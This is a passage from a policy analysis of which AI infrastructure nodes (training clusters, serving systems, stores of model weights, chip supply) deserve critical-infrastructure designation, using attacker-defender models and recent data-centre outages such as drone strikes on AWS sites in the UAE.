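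Whether splitting a training run across several sites makes it more resilient depends on the software. If every site must report before the next step begins, losing any one stops the whole run, so each added site is another way for it to fail. If the software can continue without a missing site, losing one only slows the run. An inspector could not tell which kind of software is in use by looking at the buildings.

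Training across multiple sites also weakens any rule based on site size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few big data centres unless an agreement restricts large runs, which would give evaders a reason to spread out. They recommend tracking the chips themselves, because few companies make them and hidden data centres may be hard to find.

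### Megawatts, chips and operations

A designation rule could define a critical training cluster by its electrical power, its number of chips or the number of computing operations used to train a model. All three are fairly easy to state in a law, but recent figures show problems with each.

Power is the easiest to observe from outside, but the same number of megawatts supports more computing as chips improve. Epoch finds that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing every seven, which implies that computing per megawatt at the largest sites doubles roughly every two years. Computing per megawatt also varies between countries. Xataka cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's, so a Chinese site with the same power would do about 40 percent as much computing.

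A low threshold covers many sites whose loss would have little effect. The United States has about 56 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in Világgazdaság. A site at the 1-megawatt threshold in Britain's bill would be less than 0.002 percent of that.

Counting chips has a similar weakness. Horinger holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s, so it would meet a threshold of 100,000 chips but not one of 100,000 H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents are the better measure of computing power, but a fixed threshold still becomes outdated quickly. Only the largest site had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024, but more than 20 of the sites in Epoch's data had done so by mid-June 2026.

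Neither measure shows what a site is for. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, where the full project would draw power on a gigawatt scale. Any threshold written for training clusters would probably cover it. Yet DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them.

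Training operations describe a model rather than a building, and the past year's events weakened the case for this measure more than for the other two. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. His colleague Sam McCandlish said these included some models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed them. McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June and expects it to cover more of its own models.

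*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that the disclosure is bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may still be above 10<sup>26</sup>. The calculations in the table below show that the post's worry is reasonable. They assume that a site runs without interruption at 40 percent of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision way of computing. With 16-bit arithmetic, the times would be about twice as long.

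| Site | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | About a month | About 10 months |
| Horinger (81,000 H100-equivalents) | About 2 days | About 18 days |
| Colossus 2 (1.1 million, projected) | About 3 hours | About 32 hours |

A site with 7 percent of the largest one's capacity could therefore supply the computation for most of 2026's Claude models in under three weeks each. Its operator would also need Anthropic's methods, which are probably harder to obtain than the chips. Even a site with 5,000 H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a month. It would draw roughly 6 to 9 megawatts, which is below the 10-megawatt limit in Britain's bill for sites that companies run only for their own needs.

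Size is still useful as a first filter. A regulator could require the operator of every site above a certain size to report what the site runs and for whom, then base designation on the answers. The size threshold could be low because answering a questionnaire costs much less than meeting a security standard.

### Who depends on serving systems

The systems that run AI models for users have the strongest claim to be critical, because an outage harms those users at once. The amount of harm depends partly on concentration, for which public figures are more precise on who owns the hardware than on who uses which model. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI owned roughly four-fifths of the computing power at the sites Epoch listed as running in June 2026. That figure probably overstates their share of the world total, because Epoch's list over-represents large sites.

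Rivals can also be linked in ways that ownership figures don't show. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic rents computing capacity from Google, which has competing models. Epoch also lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. A customer that relies on Anthropic and keeps SpaceXAI as a backup would have two separate companies on its list of suppliers. But if both served their users from Colossus 2, one failure there could interrupt both services.

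Using several data centres protects a developer against losing one of them, but much less against a fault in software that all the sites share, such as a login service or the system that sends each request to a free machine. For a large provider, these shared systems are probably more critical than any single site.

### How fast customers can switch

Public measurements of how long it takes to switch AI providers are scarce. A customer has to notice the failure, send its requests to another provider and check that the new model does the job. Redirecting requests can take minutes if the customer already has an account with the second provider and has written its software to work with both. Checking the results may take much longer, because models respond differently to the same instructions. A shop that uses a model to write product descriptions can accept some odd results for a day, but a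 hospital that uses one to summarise patient records can't, so it would need to have tested the backup beforehand.

Even well-prepared customers can switch only if another provider has spare capacity. Suppose three providers each serve 80 units of demand and have capacity for 100. If one fails, the other two can take on 40 of its 80 units, and the rest goes unserved. In practice, spare capacity seems scarce, since Világgazdaság reports that rental prices for AI chips are rising as demand grows.

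Training clusters could help here. In the example, if the two surviving providers each paused some training and freed another 20 units, together they could serve everyone. This gives some training clusters a public importance they would otherwise lack. It would work only where the cluster holds the right model and has good enough links to users. Developers would also need a reason to interrupt their own research for a rival's customers. A regulator could ask them to agree on terms in advance, much as electricity networks pay generators to stay on standby.

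### Open-weight models as a backup

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models have an advantage as backups, because a hospital that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or cuts off service.

Their quality has also improved. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so the comparison may favor its model. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Many customers don't need the best model, though.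 A model some months behind could take over summarizing a hospital's records, but might not replace the one a security team uses to find software flaws.

Hardware is the larger obstacle. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least five servers, or three if compressed to half a byte per parameter. Few hospitals own even one such server. Most would have to rent the chips from a cloud company, perhaps the one that had just failed, and would compete with every other customer looking for a replacement.

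An open-weight model is a good substitute if the customer has already tested it and reserved machines to run it. If a whole economy lost a major provider without warning, open-weight models would solve only part of the problem, because customers could get the weights for free but would still have to pay for the computing power to run them.

### How many copies of the weights to keep

Serving a model from more sites makes an outage less likely, but it also creates more places from which the weights could be stolen, because each site holds a copy. Building a second power station doesn't create a similar theft risk.

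Suppose each site has a 5 percent chance per year of losing its copy and a 1 percent chance of having it stolen, and what happens at one site doesn't affect the others. With n copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.05<sup>n</sup>, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
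| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | About 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | About one in ten trillion | 9.6% |

The second copy provides nearly all the protection against loss. It cuts the chance of losing every copy by 4.75 percentage points and adds about 1 point to the chance of theft. A third copy raises the chance of theft by about four times as much as it lowers the chance of total loss. If a theft is more than about five times as bad as losing the model, one copy is safer than two.

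Developers and governments may disagree about how many copies of a model to keep. A company that loses its only copy bears most of the cost itself, since it has to train the model again, but much of the harm from a stolen copy may fall on people who have never dealt with the company. A developer left to itself would therefore tend to keep more copies than the public would want. A designation rule that required only continuity of service would encourage it to keep even more.

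The assumption that sites are independent distorts both columns. Several copies can disappear together if one administrator's account can delete them all, or if the same faulty software manages every site. If an event like this has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of losing all three copies rises from about 0.01 percent to about 0.51 percent, and going from three copies to ten would barely reduce it. Shared causes have the opposite effect on theft. If one stolen password opened every site or none, ten copies would be no more exposed than one, although that password would be extremely valuable.

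Security also varies between sites, and thieves can choose their target, so the risk of theft depends on the weakest site that holds a usable copy. If nine sites have excellent security and the tenth has poor security, a thief will probably go to the tenth, and an average of 1 percent per site would be misleading.

Developers can soften the trade-off because some copies are less exposed than others. A backup can stay encrypted and offline, with the key stored elsewhere, while a copy that serves users usually has to be on a networked machine. Suppose a developer keeps one copy in service at the original 1 percent risk of theft and two offline backups at 0.1 percent each. The chance of losing all three is still about 0.01 percent, but the chance of a theft is only about 1.2 percent instead of 3 percent. The backups can't serve users during an outage, though, so they protect the service much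 less than the model.

Checkpoints should be counted too, because a late one may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model, and a long training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints. This is a second reason to consider a training cluster critical. Interrupting the cluster might harm few people outside the company, but the cluster could hold the most valuable weights in the country before any customer has used them.

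### Levels of security for weights

In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo proposed five security levels for model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are useful because they tie precautions to a particular kind of attacker, which a general requirement for "proportionate" security does not. By August 2025 Nevo had written an essay titled *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation cites. The title suggests that much work remained to reach that level.

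More recent evidence comes mostly from developers themselves. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had delayed a training run to improve protection against theft of its weights, according to Tech Trenches. UA.News reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing other companies' software with its own. These are substantial measures, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But the number of vulnerabilities fixed doesn't show how many remain, and Anthropic has not said which of RAND's levels it meets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it, check its safety practices and report incidents, which could provide better evidence.

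Isolation suits training well but is much harder to apply to a model that has to answer the public. An isolated cluster would also make a poor reserve during an outage, because engineers would first have to connect it to the outside world. A developer that isolates its clusters to protect against theft may therefore have less backup capacity when a serving system fails.

Limits on outgoing data might partly reconcile the two. Scher and Thiergart discuss restricting the links around a group of chips so that they can answer users in text but can't take part in training elsewhere. The same kind of limit would slow the theft of model weights. At 1 gigabit per second, copying 2.8 terabytes takes a little over six hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 26 days, which gives defenders much more time to notice. That rate is still enough to send hundreds of thousands of words a second. The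 limit would not stop someone who carried the weights out on a storage device.

A government would also have to decide which weights deserve the highest level. The number of training operations is a poor guide, as the Claude figures show. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better, but the measure ignores later training, which can make a model much more capable. In Kaplan's example, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of capabilities (137 against 149). A security rule based on loss would have protected the weaker model first. Kaplan favours testing what models can do once training is complete, and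 this also seems the best way to decide which weights to guard.

### Power, chips and networks

All of these systems depend on suppliers outside the building. Power matters most in the short term, because batteries and generators can run a site for only a limited time. Cooling is nearly as urgent at AI sites. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, air alone can't cool the densest racks of chips, so many sites use liquid cooling, and a fault in that system could force operators to shut down machines that still have electricity.

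A shared power supply can make a region critical even when no single site in it is. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has 89 data centres operating or planned, according to Világgazdaság, and companies have committed to about 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in the area. A regulator who assessed each data centre separately could rate all 89 as moderately important and overlook what happens if the region's grid fails. Some of the projects can connect directly to their own power plants, which would reduce their shared dependence on the grid.

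An internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other, matters mainly for serving models to users. If it fails, users may lose access to a model while the chips keep running and the weights stay safe. Other routes can often carry the traffic, so the exchange's importance depends on how much spare capacity they have. A training run at a single site could continue almost undisturbed, but one spread over several sites might stop.

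Chips are the hardest of these supplies to replace. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) cites research showing that customers have few alternatives to Nvidia, partly because so much AI software is written for its chips, and that Nvidia in turn relies on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei couldn't replace that supply soon. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that even if Huawei increased its output of AI chips a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

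The harm would come slowly, however. If TSMC stopped production, chips already installed would keep working, and hospitals would not be affected that day. Over the following months, developers would struggle to expand or to replace failed parts. A chip factory would rank far below a substation on a test of harm in the first 72 hours, but probably above it on a test of harm over two years. Designation by one country also has little effect on a factory in another, except through pressure on the companies that buy the factory's chips.

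### Which nodes are critical for what

| Function to protect | Most critical nodes | Less critical than they look |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent services built on a model, such as emergency dispatch | The serving system, its shared software and anything its backup also uses | Large training sites that serve nobody |
| Everyday use of AI by the public | Software shared across a major provider's sites | Any single data centre of a provider with spare capacity |
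| Keeping powerful models away from hostile states | Every site with a usable copy of the weights, including checkpoints | Offline backups with separate keys |
| Developing the next generation of models | Chip supply, and the few largest clusters | Small clusters that others can replace |
| Recovery after a major loss | Chip supply, spare computing capacity and tested backup models | Open weights without machines to run them |

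Each of these functions suits a different level of designation. Serving mostly calls for designating entities, because the shared software belongs to a company and the risk isn't confined to one building. Protecting weights calls for designating individual assets, including small sites that hold a copy. The case for designating training clusters is weaker unless they hold valuable weights or could serve as a reserve.

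## What models of attack and defence predict

A government that knows which nodes are critical still has to decide how much to protect each one. Economists and political scientists have built models of this decision that are simpler than interdiction models and predict where an attacker will strike after seeing which sites the defender has strengthened.

### One attacker and two sites

Suppose a country would lose 100 units from a successful attack on site A and 80 from one on site B, and that an attack on either site succeeds half the time. An attacker who can strike only once picks the site with the higher expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by the chance of success. The expected loss is 100 × 0.5 = 50 at A and 80 × 0.5 = 40 at B, so the attacker strikes A.

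The government then designates A, and new security measures cut the chance of a successful attack there to 0.1. The expected loss from an attack on A is now only 10, so the attacker goes to B, where it is still 40. A's vulnerability has fallen by four-fifths, but the country's expected loss has fallen by only one-fifth.

Dividing the same protection between the sites does more. Suppose the government can take a total of 0.4 off the two chances of success. If it takes x off A's and the rest off B's, the sites are equally attractive when

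100(0.5 − x) = 80(0.5 − (0.4 − x))

which gives x ≈ 0.233. The chance of success is then about 0.267 at A and 0.333 at B, and the expected loss is about 26.7 at either site. No other division does better, because moving protection from one site to the other would give the attacker a target worth more than 26.7.

Accidents, unlike attacks, aren't aimed at a particular site. If a fire is equally likely at either site and does its full damage half the time, the expected loss without protection is (50 + 40)/2 = 45. Protecting A alone cuts it to (10 + 40)/2 = 25, slightly better than the 26.7 from dividing the protection. The best plan therefore depends on the mix of threats. In this example, dividing the protection is better if more than one incident in nine is an attack. Attacks probably far exceed that share at stores of model weights, where the main fear is theft, but may not exceed it for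 a serving system that fails mostly through faulty updates.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses this kind of problem for any number of sites. The defender has a limited budget, and in the simplest version, money spent at one site has no effect on the others. The defender does best by making the attacker's best option as poor as possible. To do this, the defender strengthens the most attractive site until it is only as attractive as the second, then strengthens both until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out. The remaining sites get nothing. The number of sites worth protecting therefore depends on the budget, which is awkward for a designation rule that fixes its list before the budget is set.

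Powell also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as intelligence work. In the example, stopping one attack in five before it reached either site would cut the expected loss from 50 to 40. The government got the same reduction by cutting A's vulnerability by four-fifths, but stopping attacks early gives the attacker no reason to switch targets. Warning every operator about a flaw in software they all use could have a similar effect.

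An earlier paper by Powell, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), criticised the Department of Homeland Security for not treating terrorists as fully strategic in its approach to risk, and argued that this could lead to a significant misallocation of money. In the two-site example, for instance, an official who multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence while holding threat fixed would expect protecting A to cut the loss from 50 to 10.

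### When protecting one site moves risk or adds to it

Protecting A alone helps only if an attack on the next target would do less expected harm than an attack on A would have done before. The benefit can't exceed the difference between the two, which is 10 in the example, however secure A becomes. Once an attack on A has less than a 0.4 chance of success, the attacker switches to B, and any further spending on A is wasted.

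Protecting one copy of a model's weights may not reduce the expected loss at all if another copy is left exposed. Suppose A and B each hold a copy of the same weights, and a theft from either would cause a loss of 100. If only A is protected, the thief targets B, and the expected loss stays at 50. Dividing the protection equally would cut it to 30. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calls this a weakest-link problem, because the defender has to protect every point while the attacker needs to breach only one.

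Protecting A can also increase the country's expected loss if the attacker and the country value the sites differently. Suppose A is a famous laboratory and B is a small company whose model helps dispatch ambulances. The attacker still values them at 100 and 80, perhaps for the publicity, but the country would lose 50 from an attack on A and 120 from one on B. At first the attacker strikes A, and the country's expected loss is 25. Once A's chance of success falls to 0.1, the attacker switches to B and the expected loss rises to 60. If the government could protect only A, it should stop adding protection just before the attacker would switch, when the expected loss is about 20. If it could protect both, it should divide the protection as before but leave A slightly more attractive to the attacker than B, for an expected loss of about 13.3.

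| Situation | No new protection | Protect A only | Divide the protection | Effect of protecting A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker; sites worth 100 and 80 | 50 | 40 | 26.7 | Moves most of the risk |
| Accident, equally likely at either site | 45 | 25 | 26.7 | Reduces risk |
| Thief; same weights at both sites | 50 | 50 | 30 | Only moves risk |
| Attacker prefers A, but losing B does more harm | 25 | 60 | 13.3 | Increases risk |

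Designating sites by size is likely to leave attackers with other targets that are almost as valuable. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those over 100 storeys get it. If attackers move to buildings of 99 storeys, society gains very little, although the owners of the tallest buildings gain a lot and have good reason to lobby for public money. A megawatt threshold for data centres has the same weakness if attackers don't much mind which large site they hit. It works better if the sites above the threshold are much more valuable than those just below it.

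### Defenders who don't know what attackers want

Governments don't know how attackers value each site. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models this uncertainty, and Bier explains the model in her report. In the model, the attacker sees the defences and chooses one site, but the defender has only a probability distribution over how the attacker values the sites. Extra spending at a site always lowers the chance of a successful attack there, but by less each time and never to zero.

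With this uncertainty, each improvement at A makes an attack on B somewhat more likely, rather than suddenly switching the attacker's choice from one site to the other. Bier and colleagues find that the defender should sometimes leave a site undefended, and should sometimes refuse extra security at a site even if it is free. Both results follow from displacement, because a site that matters little to the country can draw attacks away from one that matters a lot. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks could be a sign of a successful strategy, but a minister would find this hard to say after an attack, and it would do little to console the site's owner.

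If N sites look identical to the defender, each has a 1/N chance of being the target, while the cost of protecting it stays about the same as N grows. Once N is large enough, a central defender who counts the cost of protection should protect none of them. If one site is more likely to attract an attack, the defender should concentrate on that one. This supports a short list of AI sites over a long one, as long as the listed sites do stand out to attackers. Britain's 1-megawatt threshold would be hard to justify on these grounds, although it may still be sensible for protecting against accidents.

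Separate owners tend to spend too much on protection that diverts attackers to other sites. In an invented example, two identical data centres each stand to lose 100, attacks succeed half the time, and the attacker picks one site at random. Each owner expects to lose 25. For 10 units, an owner can cut the chance of success to 0.4, which sends the attacker to the other site. If only one owner pays, its expected cost falls from 25 to 10 and its neighbour's rises to 50, so the neighbour pays as well. The attacker then chooses at random again, and each owner's expected cost is 30, of which 10 is protection and 20 is attack losses. Both owners are worse off than before, but a regulator who counted only attack losses would see an improvement, because the total fell from 50 to 40.

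Bier calls this a "security race" and argues that a single decision-maker would avoid it by taking both owners' losses into account. A government doesn't necessarily act as a single decision-maker. If one agency is responsible for data centres and another for the electricity grid, each may be content to push attackers towards the other's sector. Insurers could help, because a company that insures many sites pays for the damage whichever one is attacked.

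Bier and colleagues also find that the defender does better to announce its defences than to hide them, since visible defences can steer attackers towards less harmful targets. In the two-site example, secretly protecting A helps only if the attacker guesses wrong and strikes A, for an expected loss of 10. If the attacker guesses correctly and strikes B, the expected loss is 40.

Bier lists several exceptions, some of which fit AI well. Secrecy is more useful when a defence can't be divided among all the targets, as with air marshals, who can't be on every flight. It can also help when attackers don't know which targets are valuable. Computer security teams already set up decoys, known as honeypots, for thieves who don't know which machine holds the information they want. A developer could do the same with worthless files that look like model weights. Some hackers also prefer well-defended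 systems because breaking into them is more impressive, so an official designation could attract them.

Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) examines a related dilemma, in which a defender wants to spend more on a site it knows is weak, but the attacker may infer the weakness from the spending. A public grant to fix the security of one named laboratory would have this problem, while a standard that applied to every laboratory would reveal much less.

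### When one firm's security depends on another's

Displacement gives owners a reason to spend too much, but shared networks can give them a reason to spend too little. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows this with two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. Each can check the bags its own passengers hand over, but not those transferred from the other airline. Screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own baggage. If one airline doesn't screen, the other has a 10 percent chance of receiving a bomb in a transferred bag. A second bomb adds no further loss.

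If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile, because it costs 185 and removes an expected loss of 200. If the other doesn't, an airline that screens pays 185 and still faces an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, for a total of 285. If it doesn't screen either, its expected loss is 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280, where 0.8 is the chance that its own baggage has not already destroyed the plane, so not screening is slightly cheaper. There are therefore two stable outcomes. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. They can get stuck in the worse one because neither would gain by changing alone.

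This happens when screening costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, both airlines screen whatever the other does. Between 200 and 280, neither screens, although both would be better off if both did.

The problem is worse on computer networks, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities, protecting a machine is worth 200 to its owner if every other machine is secure. If ten others are unprotected, it is worth only about 70, since one of them will probably infect the machine anyway. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the value approaches zero. AI companies that let many contractors and customers into their systems could face a similar problem.

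A compulsory standard is easiest to justify under these conditions. In the airline example, requiring both airlines to screen would save each of them 95. A fine of just over 5 for not screening would be enough, since airlines acting in their own interest would screen rather than pay it. The rule might not have to cover every firm. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) looks for the smallest group of firms whose investment would lead all the others to invest. With two identical airlines, that group is a single airline, because once one screens, the other has reason to follow. Designating a few well-connected AI companies could therefore improve security at companies the rule doesn't cover.

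The optimism depends on the assumption, which Kunreuther and Heal acknowledge, that the chances of attack stay fixed whatever the firms do. They contrast this with burglar alarms. If a burglar picks one of ten identical houses at random and one of them puts up an alarm sign, the risk to each of the others rises from one in ten to one in nine. A hidden alarm doesn't divert the burglar, and may protect the neighbours by making the whole street riskier to rob.

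Which of these models better fits AI infrastructure probably depends on the kind of attack. An intruder who moves from a contractor's network into a laboratory resembles the transferred bag, so better security at the contractor also protects the laboratory. A saboteur choosing between two buildings resembles the burglar. A single designation rule could therefore reduce risk at other companies by setting software requirements, while pushing risk towards them by requiring fences and guards.

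### One provider or two

Designation can also change the number of providers. Suppose two independent providers each serve half the market and each has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. The expected loss is 2 percent of the market, and the chance that both fail is 0.04 percent. If a designated provider with better security takes over the whole market and has a 1 percent chance of failing, the expected loss halves to 1 percent, but the chance of losing the whole market rises 25-fold, from 0.04 percent to 1 percent.

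The single provider still leads to more expected harm if an outage across the whole market is more than about four times as bad as an outage across half of it. A full outage is probably only twice as bad for a tool that writes product descriptions, but it could be far more than four times as bad for hospitals, because patients could otherwise have gone to hospitals in the unaffected half.

The result can reverse if customers can switch providers, even if harm grows no faster than the outage. If each of the two providers had enough spare capacity to take on just over half of the other's customers, having two would give a lower expected loss than having one, and a much lower chance of total loss. Common-mode failures, which take down both providers at once, weaken the case for having two. If a quarter of each provider's failures came from a shared login service, the chance of losing both would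 be about 0.5 percent, and total loss would be only about twice as likely with a single provider.

The calculation also changes if the attacker can strike only once. An attack has a 2 percent chance of taking out half the market if there are two providers, and a 1 percent chance of taking out all of it if there is one. The expected loss is 1 percent of the market either way, so the single provider's better security doesn't reduce the average loss. A column on VoxEU, a site for economic research, adds that a large cloud provider is a richer target, which could attract more attacks or more determined ones. It says that moving banks to the cloud generally makes small failures less common and major ones "rarer but even more damaging". The column still favours designating cloud providers, along with encouraging banks that perform similar essential functions to use different providers.

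*Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), a study for the EU's financial markets regulator, uses real outage data in a model of this kind. It models 20 financial firms that settle trades through a clearing house, and counts an event as systemic if three are down together for at least two hours. Judging by figures from clearing houses and Google Cloud, cloud outages started about a third as often as outages of firms' own systems but took about three times as long to fix. In the model, moving the firms to a few cloud providers made a systemic event about a thousand times as likely. Giving each firm a backup with another provider brought the risk back to roughly its original level.

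The factor of a thousand is too high to take literally. In the model, firms running their own systems never fail from a shared cause, which makes the starting risk extremely small, and Asensio and colleagues warn that this exaggerates the difference. The finding about backups has the opposite problem, because it depends on the assumption that cloud providers don't share weaknesses either. A more robust finding seems to be that firms may not buy enough backup on their own, because part of the benefit goes to the rest of the system.

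Asensio and colleagues also find that, if only outages of eight hours or more do systemic harm, repairing outages twice as fast meets the study's risk target, while halving the number of outages does not. The cloud data imply a 24 percent chance of repair in any hour, so about 15 percent of outages last eight hours or more. Doubling that chance to 48 percent cuts the share to about 1 percent. For serving systems, a duty to practise recovery may therefore reduce risk more than another layer of prevention.

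Customers can reduce their losses from an outage by having a backup. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, model a customer who loses income at the full rate until a backup starts, loses it at a reduced rate until the service returns, and then recovers gradually. In a ten-hour outage, a backup that starts after two hours and restores three-quarters of normal activity would cut the loss before recovery to the equivalent of four hours at the full rate. Lopez and Nkameni advise insurers to balance their customers across cloud providers so that one failure doesn't produce too many claims at once. This protects the insurer, but it does less for a country where most companies use the same cloud, because the companies one insurer turns away still depend on that cloud.

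*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that firms choosing an AI model should consider how many others in their sector rely on it, but that no single firm can fully see this. A regulator could collect this information and share it with them.

### Deterrence, effort and learning

The two-site example assumes that the attacker always strikes somewhere. Bier adds an opportunity cost, which is whatever the attacker gives up or risks by attacking, such as money, retaliation or the chance to attack another country. If the attacker strikes only when an attack is worth at least 30, dividing the protection between A and B prevents an attack, because attacking the best target is then worth only 26.7. Protecting only A doesn't prevent one, because attacking B is still worth 40. When the opportunity cost is high, a modest improvement at every site can do much more than the basic model predicts.

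That cost may be falling. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how advanced AI affects infrastructure security, lists cheaper attacks and a larger pool of attackers among AI's main consequences. If the cost in the example fell from 30 to 20, the attacker would return and the expected loss would rise from zero back to 26.7, even with no change at either site. Deterrence also varies with the type of attack. A state that bombed a data centre could expect retaliation, while one that copied model weights undetected would risk much less.

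*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* lets the attacker choose how much effort to make, and finds that extra protection can increase or reduce that effort. If a determined intelligence service put in enough work to raise its chance of success at A from 0.1 back to 0.45, A would again be the best target, with an expected loss of 45. The country would keep only half of the already small gain from protecting A. The attack would also use more of the service's resources, which matters if it has other operations to run.

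Most of these models also describe a single attack, so they leave out what each side learns from earlier attacks. A group that fails at A may learn how A's guards respond and try again. A failed attempt on one laboratory can also warn the others, if they hear about it. Sharing incident reports is therefore more valuable than a single-attack model would suggest.

The numbers are the weakest part of applying these models to AI, because nobody has good estimates of how much damage the loss of particular sites would do or how likely an attack on them is to succeed. Small errors can matter a great deal. If the damage from losing B were really 105 instead of 80, the attacker would have preferred B from the start, and the money spent on protecting A would have achieved nothing.

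## What outages and attacks on data centres show

Models of attack and defence require figures for how often nodes fail, how far the damage spreads and how soon customers can switch to an alternative. Past incidents supply some of these figures, but the sample is skewed because companies publish detailed accounts mainly of failures too big to hide, and outsiders rarely hear about outages that backups prevented. In most of the best-documented cases since 2024, the damage came from the operator's own software or equipment rather than from an attacker.

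### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, each with several availability zones, separate sites that back each other up if one loses power or catches fire. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) when Iran attacked targets there on 1 March 2026. Drones hit two of its data centres, and another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

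Separate zones did fail together. In a statement quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS described two of its three UAE zones as significantly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they relied on the other two. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 AWS services were affected.

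Losing two zones is much worse than losing one because many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when two copies confirm it. These databases keep working if one zone fails, but if two fail they stop accepting changes, even though a full copy survives. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the loss of two zones broke standard recovery plans, which rely on several zones within one region.

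Those plans rely on zones failing independently, but a war can damage two at once, and extra generators at each site would do little to prevent that.

Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reported that AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. A customer that chose nearby Bahrain would still have been exposed to the war. Drone activity disrupted AWS there for a second time later in March, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. A bank that had to keep its data in the UAE would have had only the surviving zone. AWS has not published how many customers moved, where they went or how long it took. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected its recovery to be "prolonged".

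The strikes are relevant to displacement only if Iran meant to hit AWS, and Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* could not establish that in the first days. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) treats the strikes as a sign that data centres are attractive targets, which is plausible but assumes Iran hit them on purpose. No duty on an operator would have stopped the drones, but a duty to rehearse the loss of a whole cloud region might have shortened the disruption.

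### A fire in one government building

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion backup battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving the batteries away from the servers to make the site safer. According to the government, the fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 systems. Cooling failed, so operators shut down the other systems to protect them. The government first counted 647 stopped systems and later 709.

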